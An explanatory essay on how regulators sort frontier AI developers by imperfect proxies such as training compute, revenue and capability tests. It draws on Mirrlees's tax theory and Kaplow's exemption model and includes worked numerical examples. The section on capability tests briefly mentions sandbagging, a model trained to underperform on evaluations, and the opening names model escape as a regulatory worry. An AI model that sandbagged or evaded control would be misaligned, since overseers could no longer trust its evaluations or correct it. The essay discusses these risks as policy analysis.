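# Regulating AI developers when only noisy proxies of capability are observable

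## What regulators want to know and what they can see

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law that places safety duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine American, European and voluntary schemes up to June 2026 and found that they share the same core: developers assess their models' risks, take steps to reduce them, and publish a document explaining how. The schemes differ in which developers they cover. Lawmakers want to reach those whose models could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a major cyberattack, or could escape their developer's control. Officials cannot observe that danger directly, but they can find out, more or less, how much computing went into a model and what its developer earns and spends, and current laws sort developers mainly by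 such quantities. Economists have studied the same problem for half a century in income taxation, where the state sees what people earn but would rather know what they are able to earn.

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each train a model with 4 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Alder's model drafts letters and translates contracts. The firm removed virology papers and attack code from the training data and runs the model only on its own servers. Birch spent much of its training run teaching its model to find and exploit software flaws, then published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run it without safeguards. A rule that starts at 10^25 operations covers both firms, and one that starts at 10^26 covers neither. No threshold on training operations can separate them, because both models used the same number.

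Suppose Alder's model causes an expected $1 million of harm a year and Birch's causes $400 million, and that a package of duties costs either firm $20 million a year and halves the harm. An official who knew all this would put the duties on Birch alone, for a net gain of $180 million a year. Covering both firms would yield $160.5 million, because Alder's $20 million prevents only $500,000 of harm, and covering neither would yield nothing. Missing Birch is thus about nine times as costly as needlessly covering Alder, which seems to favor a low threshold unless firms like Alder greatly outnumber firms like Birch. With ten Alders for every Birch at the same level of compute, the duties would cost more than they save.

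### The terms

A developer's *hidden type* is a fact about it that matters to the regulator and that only the developer knows. Birch's hidden type is how dangerous its model is. A *proxy* is an observable quantity, such as training compute or revenue, that the regulator uses in place of the hidden type. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). People often misread the abbreviation as a rate per second. 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second need a little over nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP and about a month to reach 10^25.

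A *threshold* is a value of a proxy above which extra duties apply. Under a 10^26 threshold, Birch is a *false negative*, a dangerous developer that the rule misses. Under a 10^25 threshold, Alder is a *false positive*, a harmless developer that the rule catches.

Developers respond to the rule, so the regulator also has to ask whether a scheme is *incentive compatible*, meaning that each type does best by choosing the option, or making the report, meant for it. Suppose the regulator asks every developer whether its model is dangerous and imposes the $20 million package on those that answer yes. Birch saves $20 million by answering no, so the scheme fails. Let C(a, b) be the total cost to a developer of type b when it behaves as type a is supposed to. The scheme is incentive compatible if C(b, b) ≤ C(a, b) for every pair of types a and b. A compute threshold can fail the same test even if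 no developer lies. A developer that had planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP can stop just short of a 10^26 threshold, and will do so if the remaining training is worth less to it than the duties cost.

### What tax theory contributes

The economist James Mirrlees worked out how this kind of behaviour affects an income tax in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (1971). In his model, the government wants to tax ability but observes only income, so able people can earn less to look less able.

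Suppose one worker can produce $100 of output an hour and another $50, and both work 40 hours a week, earning $4,000 and $2,000. A government that could see ability could take $1,000 a week from the abler worker and give it to the other, leaving each with $3,000. If it sees only earnings, it has to tax anyone earning $4,000 and give the $1,000 to anyone earning $2,000. The abler worker can then work 20 hours, earn $2,000, receive $1,000 from the government, and have the same $3,000 for half the work, so the tax raises no money.

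Suppose the abler worker values a free hour at $30, so the twenty free hours are worth $600. The worker will keep earning $4,000 only if that leaves at least $600 more to spend than earning $2,000 would. If the government takes a tax T from the abler worker and gives it to the other, the condition is (4,000 − T) − (2,000 + T) ≥ 600, so T can be at most $700. The abler worker then keeps $300 more than under the original plan. This $300 is an *information rent*, the gain a scheme has to leave to one type so that it does not imitate another.

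Mirrlees's general version has a range of abilities. A person who can produce n an hour and earns z works z/n hours and has z − T(z) to spend after tax. The government picks the tax schedule T that maximizes total welfare, knowing that each person will respond by choosing the z that suits them best. Every schedule faces this constraint because it comes from people's behaviour.

Regulating AI closely resembles this tax problem. Capability, or the risk that comes with it, corresponds to ability; training compute or revenue corresponds to income; and safety duties correspond to the tax. A developer that trims its training run to stay under a threshold is acting like the more able worker who works a short week to pay less tax. The theory of screening, in which the regulator offers a set of options from which different types make different choices, has the same origin.

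The analogy breaks down in several ways that matter for designing rules. Mirrlees's workers are born with a fixed ability, whereas capability belongs to a developer's models and changes within months. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 2026 statement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contrasts the systems of a few years ago, which could barely write code, with Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities. Developers also partly choose their type. A worker who cuts back to twenty hours a week is as able as before, but a developer that trains a smaller model to escape a rule may end up with a less dangerous one. Some of what a tax economist would count as distortion is therefore an effect the safety regulator wants. How much depends on how closely compute is linked to danger, and Alder and Birch give reason to doubt that the link is tight.

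The number of regulated parties also matters. A tax authority deals with millions of people, so it can know the distribution of abilities without knowing any one person's, and its mistakes average out. Only a handful of companies can train the largest models, so their regulator has no distribution to work from, and a single false negative could have serious consequences. But the regulator can examine each company individually, which a tax authority can't do with millions of people.

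Somebody receives the $700 in the example, whereas the money Alder spends on needless compliance is lost. This makes false positives worse than they are in tax theory. Regulators also rarely pay transfers, so they usually lack the easiest way of leaving a developer an information rent. A regulator that cannot pay has to offer something else of value, such as lighter duties or faster approval.

Finally, the purpose is to prevent extreme harms, not to redistribute income. The American laws define catastrophic risk by deaths in the dozens or damage above $1 billion. A safety rule that is right on average, which would be good enough for a tax schedule, may still miss Birch. Despite these differences, the same constraint applies. Developers will respond to whatever the regulator measures, and a rule that doesn't account for this is likely to disappoint.

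### The thresholds in December 2026

President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the 10^26 FLOP threshold into American policy, when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, traces that history and finds no strong technical basis for the number or for its European counterpart, 10^25. Legislators have nonetheless kept to the two figures. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records, and New York's legislature replaced its own definition with California's wording in March 2026. Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework in June that uses the lower European figure alongside a financial test.

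| Rule or proposal | Compute line | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP for the heaviest duties; basic duties from 10^23 | The European AI Office may also designate a model below the line; a developer above it may rebut the presumption of systemic risk | Enacted June 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Strictest duties only for developers with $500 million or more in annual revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
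| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | As in California | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | As in California | Enacted 2026 |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | None | Over $5 million of compute on the model, and over $100 million on all models in 12 months | Bill, far from passage in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act, House draft | 10^26 FLOP | As in California | Draft of June 2026; the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, grew out of it |
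| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 FLOP | Also over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Company proposal, June 2026 |
| Leaked federal draft bill | 10^25 FLOP, including later fine-tuning | Two tiers and a $500 million revenue test | Circulating in Congress without a sponsor, October 2026 |

In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI, whose estimates CSIS used, tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore cover about six times as many models. The three above 10^26 were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Claude Mythos, the model that alarmed the White House that spring, was not among them, either because it used less compute or because outsiders had no good estimate. Both explanations count against compute as a guide to danger. If outsiders had no good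 estimate, even the proxy is partly hidden from anyone who has to rely on public information.

The Mythos episode is also an example of regulation without a published proxy. After reports that the model could find vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own, the White House briefly explored a government review of the most capable systems before release, but in June settled for a voluntary scheme. Then, on 12 June, according to CSIS, the federal government issued an export control directive that cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. The directive named these two models rather than covering every model above a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that Washington already blocks models in practice, but in a "terrible ad hoc fashion" that damaged relations with allies,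 and that a formal mechanism would be much better. LawAI, a legal think tank, similarly responded to the Fable incident by calling for a transparent and legally sound process.

When officials decide case by case, a developer cannot shrink a model to just below a published threshold, and an official who looks at the model itself might well tell Alder from Birch. But the developer has little way of knowing beforehand whether its next model will be stopped, and some reason to keep quiet about what the model can do. A published threshold is cruder, but a firm can check its own position against it before spending anything on training.

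### The dispute over a 10^25 line

In mid-October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. The draft names no author, and Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, treated its origin as unconfirmed. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, settled the question by describing it as the company's June framework translated into legislative language. The draft sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's.

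David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected at once. In a post of 17 October, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He repeated the objection on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he now argued that the proposed threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP that leading models use, and that compliance costs would fall most heavily on the firms least able to absorb them.

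The point about costs is sound, though limited. Duties costing $20 million would take 40 percent of the revenue of a firm earning $50 million and 0.4 percent of the revenue of one earning $5 billion. The claim about Silicon Valley depends on the word "eventually". Epoch counted about eighteen models in May, far too few to involve most of Silicon Valley. But it projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which implies even more above 10^25. If Congress set the threshold and never changed it, Sacks would probably prove right about its reach.

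Anthropic's best reply to the complaint about small firms is its June framework, which predates the complaint and mostly answers it. The framework covers a developer only if it passes the compute threshold and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $100 million is not covered, however large its training run. Anthropic based its thresholds on its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model, and conceded that the compute required may fall.

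It applies more strongly to the leaked text, which Rijo reports defines a "frontier developer" as anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^25 FLOP. The definition has no revenue condition; the bill has two tiers, and the $500 million test appears separately. The burden on a start-up therefore depends on what the draft requires of the lower tier, and Rijo's summary puts the main duties on the biggest laboratories. The way the draft counts compute could matter as much. It adds later fine-tuning to the original training run, so on one reading a small firm that modestly adjusts someone else's very large open model has trained a frontier model itself, though drafters could rule out that reading by adding a sentence.

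In publicly defending the draft, Cimino used "thresholds" to mean how much harm must be in prospect before a court may block a model, not the compute line. The harm test, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, comes from California law, and Cimino agreed that it was probably time to revisit it. Safety advocates had pressed the point because their complaint was the opposite of Sacks's. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law, an argument that did not involve the compute line.

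In terms of the two invented firms, Sacks argues that a line at 10^25 FLOP will catch far more than nine Alders for every Birch. The revenue and spending test answers this well because it exempts most of the Alders without raising the compute line. But it also exempts any small Birch. A Birch with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would fall outside the June framework whatever its model could do. Governor Gavin Newsom raised this danger in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that targeted only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous".

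## Choosing a proxy

Two publications suggest four tests for a proxy: how closely it tracks risk, how early it is known, whether outsiders can verify it, and how hard it is for a developer to change it without changing the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, advises legislators to consider timing and verification, along with how hard a metric is to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) also covers the other two tests.

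Training compute doesn't track risk for Alder and Birch because it is the same for both firms. Timing matters because a developer that learns only after release that the law covers it can no longer protect the training run from thieves or screen the training data. Verification matters because firms that decide for themselves whether a rule covers them often decide that it doesn't, as Bommasani and colleagues note about an earlier AI policy in New York.

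Regulators should compare the cost of lowering the proxy without lowering risk to the cost of the duties. If the duties cost $20 million and an accountant can move the number below the threshold for $1 million, the proxy is useless near the threshold. If moving it costs $100 million, developers will leave it alone. This comparison excludes developers that lower their compute by training a weaker model, because that also lowers risk.

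In 2023, Toner and Fist summarized a series of expert workshops in Washington and listed test scores, money, energy and user numbers as proxies that could supplement compute. Seven candidate proxies now recur in laws and proposals, and none does well on all four criteria.

| Proxy | Link to risk | When known | Outside check | Cost of changing it while risk stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Moderate, weaker since reasoning models arrived in 2024 | Before training | Cloud providers' records, developers' logs | Once high, now falling |
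| Training cost | As for compute, blurred by prices and discounts | Before training | Invoices; harder if the developer owns its chips | Low where accountants can reassign shared costs |
| Research spending | Moderate for the firm, silent on which model is dangerous | Year by year, usually before release | Audited accounts | High for real cuts, low for relabelling |
| Revenue | Weak | After sales begin | Audited accounts | High, because lost sales are a real loss |
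| Users or traffic | Strong for accidents, weak for theft or a few expert attackers | After release | Good for hosted services, poor for published weights | High for a commercial service |
| Compute purchases | Weak to moderate | Before training | Sellers' records | High, unless the developer can rent through others |
| Capability test scores | Strongest, if the test matches the danger | During or after training | Only with access to the model | Low |

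### The case for compute

The argument for compute starts from scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its prediction errors. More compute lowers the loss, a lower loss usually comes with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

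Correlation falls quickly along a chain of imperfect links. Suppose that each of the three links between compute and risk has a correlation of 0.8, that the relationships are linear, and that compute affects risk only through this chain. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so compute accounts for about a quarter of the variation in risk. Even if each link had a correlation of 0.9, compute would account for only just over half.

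Compute did much better on the other three tests, at least in 2024. Chips are expensive, so developers plan large runs carefully and know how much compute they will use before training starts. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check how heavily a customer used them without seeing the model's design or data. Where a developer runs its own data centre, an auditor needs internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists training logs and a comparison of declared and logged compute among the records that companies could open. For a given architecture and training method, a developer that used less compute got a weaker model.

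Compute also tracks a developer's budget. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a training run costs about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP and about $7 million at 10^25. Both figures assume a low rental price and exclude staff and experiments, but they show why a high threshold exempted universities and small start-ups.

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeded a compute threshold would have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would mostly determine which safeguards it had to adopt. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from late 2024, defended the same arrangement for the sake of start-ups, arguing that without a filter every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, including thousands of models that foreseeably have none. Bommasani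 and colleagues were more sceptical of compute and concluded that legislators should never use it alone, but they too thought it may work best as a cheap initial screen.

### How well compute predicts capability

Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, plotted models' scores on two hard tests against estimates of their training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, most models below 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain was about 17 points, but scores varied much more around the trend. The European and Californian thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so the gap between them corresponds on average to 12 to 17 points on such tests.

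Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a much larger sample of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score y on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of capability, and its training compute c, and estimated

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + period effect + developer effect + ε.

The period effect captures progress that all developers share, the developer effect captures a firm's own methods, and ε captures what is particular to one model. The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. Differences in compute accounted for 32 percent of the variation in scores across all the models and 45 percent across models from ten major developers.

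Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. They got this figure by dividing up the score of one top model at a time. Scale accounted for 77 percent of the score of Llama 2 70B, at the start of the period, and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's, at the end. A threshold has to rank large models against each other, which this figure doesn't test, and the results for that are less encouraging. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute raised the left-hand side of the equation by only 0.47, about half as much as among all of those developers' models. That would lift a score of 50 percent to about 61 percent.

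The differences between individual models are larger still. After allowing for developer and release period, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match models at the 90th. An efficient model trained with 10^25 FLOP could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10^26, and a threshold at 10^26 would cover only the inefficient one. On MATH Level 5 the gap was 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had concentrated on mathematics. Regulators worry about specialised skills too, such as hacking and virology. If developers can concentrate on those in the same way, compute will be a poorer guide to danger than to general ability.

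The compute figures for large proprietary models are outsiders' estimates, though the main results held when the researchers left them out. A more serious weakness is that the researchers excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute used at that stage. So the best statistical evidence published in 2026 describes an earlier generation of models.

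### What training compute leaves out

The amount of compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as training methods improve. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress alone cut it by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start of that period would have taken about 1.3 × 10^25 by the end, barely above the European threshold. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) found a similar trend in model size. Among more than 5,000 openly available models, the size needed to reach a fixed average test score fell about tenfold in a year. Puri warns that developers may tune models to do well on such tests, so part of the gain may not carry over to real tasks.

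Developers have also changed how they use compute, a problem legislators can't solve just by revising the number from time to time. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90 to 99 percent of all training compute. Since late 2024 developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning afterwards, in which the model attempts problems and the training process rewards good answers. In 2025, Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that was probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond and 50 percent on MATH Level 5, while o1-high scored 77 and 95 percent. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and using the same amount for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

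OpenAI has not published the compute figures, and the training did not produce the whole gain, because o1-high also uses more compute on each answer. In a second case, the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

A law that totals all training operations counts reinforcement learning but gives every operation the same weight. Suppose one developer uses 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training alone, and another uses 9 × 10^25 on pre-training and 0.9 × 10^25 on training the model to reason. Both totals are just under California's threshold, yet the second model may be far better at hard problems. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, because later training usually added only about 1 percent more compute. That advice is now outdated, but their estimate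 that improvements after pre-training can match the effect of 5 to 20 times the compute has held up better. That is roughly the gap between the European and American thresholds.

Even within one company, a model trained with less compute can be more capable. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on useful tasks such as coding and search, although OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that new methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You gave the opinion that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

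Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. If a law counts only the compute used to train the small model, it leaves out most of the compute that produced the model's capabilities.

Finally, a model can do better without further training if it uses more compute when it answers. It can reason for longer, use tools such as a web browser, or produce many answers from which a program picks the best, a method that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls best-of-n sampling. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute to answer, though these figures are illustrative,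 not measured. Ansari also found that the EU threshold, Biden's executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice impose no duties based on compute used in answering.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that scaling laws once gave officials a rough forecast of what a planned training run would produce. If much of a model's ability comes from later training or from how a customer runs it, the size of that run becomes a less accurate proxy for capability, and officials also lose their advance forecast.

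Compute can still help a regulator find the companies at the frontier, because reasoning training works only on a strong base model, and strong base models still take large runs. Epoch AI expected the dip in compute to be temporary, because reasoning training was growing about tenfold every four months and could not continue at that pace for much more than a year without taking up the whole budget. Compute is much less useful for deciding which of two models near a threshold is more dangerous, and a regulator has to make that judgment if a sharp threshold carries heavy duties.

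### Spending and chip purchases

The vetoed SB 1047 used training cost as a proxy, with a threshold of $100 million. The relationship between cost and compute changes as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $35 million in 2026. A fixed dollar threshold therefore exempts larger and larger runs over time. Cost is also harder to determine than the number of operations. Two developers that carry out identical runs can report different costs if one rents its chips at the list price and the other gets a discount from a cloud company that has invested in it.

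Research spending covers much more of what makes a model capable than compute for the final training run does, including experiments, data and failed attempts. It would have moved in the right direction for GPT-5. Compute for the final run fell, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Regulators can also observe research spending before a model has any customers. However, because it is measured for a company and not for a model, it can show that a laboratory is working at a large scale but not which of its systems needs attention. Regulators who rely on it may also miss a small team that builds cheaply on published research.

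An advantage of using purchases of chips and cloud computing as a proxy is that the seller has its own record of each sale. But these purchases cover very different activities. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of the compute OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. A company with many customers also buys chips to answer their questions. A November 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* is that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $10 billion would pay for about 140 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. An official who saw only the invoices could not tell whether Anthropic had carried out one enormous run, many small ones or none.

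### Revenue and users

Revenue is easy to check, and developers have little reason to distort it by selling less. Hyperdimensional's April 2024 essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* used this point to argue against compute as a proxy. Firms generally want to grow, but compute is a cost they would like to cut even without regulation. A compute threshold therefore rewards developers for using less compute, which they were already trying to do.

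But revenue mostly measures how many customers a company has and what they will pay. Suppose a third developer, Cedar, has spent $600 million of its investors' money on a model that finds software flaws even better than Birch's. Cedar has not released the model, so it has no sales and no users. California's strictest duties would not apply to Cedar, and neither would Anthropic's June framework unless Cedar's research spending passed $1 billion a year. Yet someone could steal the model, or Cedar's own staff could misuse it.

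Bommasani and colleagues give DeepSeek as a real example of a small company with a hugely influential model. They add that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are also small by some conventional measures, such as number of employees, and that a rule based on company size may catch a large company in another industry that is only trying AI out. Counting only revenue from AI, as Anthropic's framework does, avoids catching that large company but does not help with Cedar.

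User numbers are a more direct proxy for risks that grow with use. If a model gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations, the harm grows with the number of conversations. A larger user base is also more likely to include someone malicious. The EU already imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes usage statistics as a potentially good measure of risk that is hard to obtain, and training compute as a reliable measurement that may be a poor proxy.

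The difficulty is greatest where developers publish their weights. Birch's model runs on other people's computers, so Birch cannot count its users, and its own servers may carry almost no traffic. User numbers also become available only after the model is in circulation. Neither a small user base nor low revenue is much reassurance about extreme harms from attacks that need only one skilled user.

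Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to match the metric to the purpose of the rule. Revenue suits an exemption for firms that cannot afford compliance, and user numbers suit duties meant to limit widespread disruption. Using either to decide which models could help build a weapon causes problems.

### Capability tests

A test of what a model can do indicates danger more directly than any of the financial measures, and it might well distinguish Alder from Birch. But the choice of test matters a great deal. Epoch AI compared individual tests with its Capabilities Index, a combined score that uses those tests as inputs, and found a median correlation of 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Most general tests therefore measure much the same thing, so a regulator needs tests of hacking to distinguish a model that is good at hacking from one that is good at translation.

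Capability tests do badly on timing and worse on resistance to manipulation. Nobody can run them before a model exists, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. Failing to find a capability does not prove that it is absent. A developer can also choose favourable tests, put little effort into drawing out the model's abilities, or train the model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Heim and Koessler rated capability tests as better correlated with risk than compute but easier to circumvent. Outsiders with access to the model can repeat the tests, but doing so takes skill and money, which is the main reason to begin with a cheaper filter.

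### Two kinds of error

Suppose 10 of 100 developers have dangerous models. A compute threshold flags 8 of the 10, with 2 false negatives, and 9 of the other 90, which are false positives. Of the 17 flagged developers, 8, or 47 percent, are dangerous. The share is this low because harmless developers are nine times as numerous, so flagging 10 percent of them adds more developers than flagging 80 percent of the dangerous ones. If only 2 of the 100 were dangerous, a threshold with the same error rates would flag an average of 1.6 dangerous developers and 9.8 harmless ones, and only 14 percent of those flagged would be dangerous.

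Raising or lowering the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table adds three more invented thresholds and prices the errors using the figures for Alder and Birch. Missing a dangerous developer forgoes $180 million a year, and covering a harmless one wastes $19.5 million.

| Threshold | Dangerous caught (of 10) | Harmless caught (of 90) | Dangerous share of those flagged | Yearly cost of errors |
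|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 2 | 71% | $939 million |
| Middle | 8 | 9 | 47% | $536 million |
| Low | 9 | 24 | 27% | $648 million |
| Very low | 10 | 60 | 14% | $1,170 million |

The middle threshold has the lowest total cost. Each step down in the threshold adds developers, and if a share p of those added is dangerous, covering them lowers the total cost when p × 180 is greater than (1 − p) × 19.5, which requires p to exceed 9.8 percent. Moving from high to middle adds 10 developers, 3 of them dangerous (30 percent), so it lowers the cost. Moving from middle to low adds 16 developers, only one of them dangerous (6 percent), so it raises the cost. Of all developers above the low threshold, 27 percent are dangerous, but that average is misleading because it includes developers the middle threshold already covers.

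The cheapest threshold depends heavily on the cost of a miss. If each dangerous model caused ten times as much expected harm, $4 billion a year instead of $400 million, a miss would forgo $1,980 million and the very low threshold would be cheapest, even though it would needlessly cover 60 firms. People who agree on how well compute predicts danger may therefore still disagree about where to set the threshold, because they disagree about how bad the worst outcomes are.

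The duties a threshold triggers matter just as much. Suppose crossing the very low threshold only obliges a developer to take a $2 million test, and the full duties follow only if the test finds danger. Testing all 70 developers costs $140 million. If the test clears every harmless firm but misses one of the ten dangerous ones, the total cost is $320 million, well below the $536 million of the best single threshold. This saving is the reason to use compute as a first filter, and it depends on the test being cheap and hard to fool.

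For some harms, any compute threshold low enough to prevent them would also block too much legitimate work. Puri estimated the compute needed to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with small models, and found that all the ordinary tasks in the comparison, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing calls, needed more. These harms are less extreme than the ones frontier laws address, and the estimates cover running models rather than training them, but the example shows that a proxy can rank harmless activity as riskier than harmful activity.

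A regulator notices when its rule covers harmless firms, because they complain and their tests come back clean. It may learn of a dangerous firm below the threshold only after an accident, because that firm has no reason to draw attention to itself. Political pressure will therefore tend to push thresholds up, regardless of how much harm each kind of error does. One remedy is to test a few uncovered developers at random. With the middle threshold, 2 of the 83 developers below it are dangerous, so testing 20 would have a 43 percent chance of including at least one dangerous developer.

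## Setting the threshold when firms can shrink to avoid it

The example above took each developer's compute as given, so each of the four thresholds caught a fixed number of developers. Real developers can train a smaller model to stay exempt. Most writing on small-firm exemptions treats such shrinking as a drawback. In *Regulation and small business*, an article for the Australian Treasury, Douglas and Land Pejoska find that uniform rules weigh more heavily on small firms relative to their size, and that lighter rules for them can raise the net benefit of regulation. They also warn that lighter rules give firms a reason not to grow. In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, Kaplow (2017; final version 2019) worked out how much damage this does and found that firms sometimes shrink too little.

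### Kaplow's model

Firms sell a product at a fixed price p. Making q units costs a firm γc(q), and each further unit costs more than the last. The firm's type, γ, is lower for more efficient firms. Officials see q but not γ. Each unit causes outsiders harm of hN if the firm is unregulated and a smaller but still positive harm of hR if it is regulated. Regulation costs the firm a fixed amount K plus k per unit. Firms that make qE units or fewer are exempt.

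Suppose the price is 10, producing q units costs γq²/2, the fixed compliance cost K is 5, the compliance cost per unit k is 1, and the threshold qE is 4 units. An unregulated firm expands until the cost of producing one more unit, γq, reaches the price, so it makes 10/γ units. A regulated firm also spends 1 per unit on compliance, so it makes 9/γ units and earns 81/(2γ) − 5. A firm that limits itself to 4 units to avoid regulation earns 40 − 8γ. The threshold is a notch, because a firm that goes even slightly above 4 units takes on about 9 in compliance costs, 5 fixed and about 4 from the per-unit cost.

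One type of firm is indifferent between the last two options. Setting 81/(2γ) − 5 equal to 40 − 8γ gives 8γ² − 45γ + 40.5 = 0, with solutions γ = 1.125 and γ = 4.5. The larger solution doesn't apply because a firm with γ = 4.5 would make only about 2 units anyway, so the indifferent firm has γ = 1.125. If it accepts regulation, it makes 8 units and earns 36 − 5 = 31. If it stays exempt, it makes 4 units and earns 40 − 9 = 31.

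| Firm's γ | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.125 | 9/γ, which is more than 8 | Regulated |
| 1.125 to 2.5 | Exactly 4 | Exempt, clustered at the threshold |
| Above 2.5 | 10/γ, which is less than 4 | Exempt, unaffected by the threshold |

The cluster ends at 2.5 because a firm with that γ would choose 4 units even without the rule. No firm makes between 4 and 8 units.

Compared with regulating every firm, the exemption makes some firms smaller and others larger. If regulation covered everyone, firms with γ below 2.25 would make more than 4 units, so those in the cluster have cut back. Less efficient firms expand because they no longer pay 1 per unit for compliance. Firms with γ above 8.1 would have closed because they couldn't cover the fixed cost of 5, but the exemption lets them stay open and cause unregulated harm.

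### When shrinking reduces harm

When the indifferent firm shrinks, it makes half as many units but each one does more harm. Total harm goes from 8hR to 4hN. If hN is 3 and hR is 2, harm falls from 16 to 12. If hN is 3 and hR is 1, it rises from 8 to 12. Shrinking increases total harm only if hN > 2hR, meaning that regulation removes more than half of the harm per unit.

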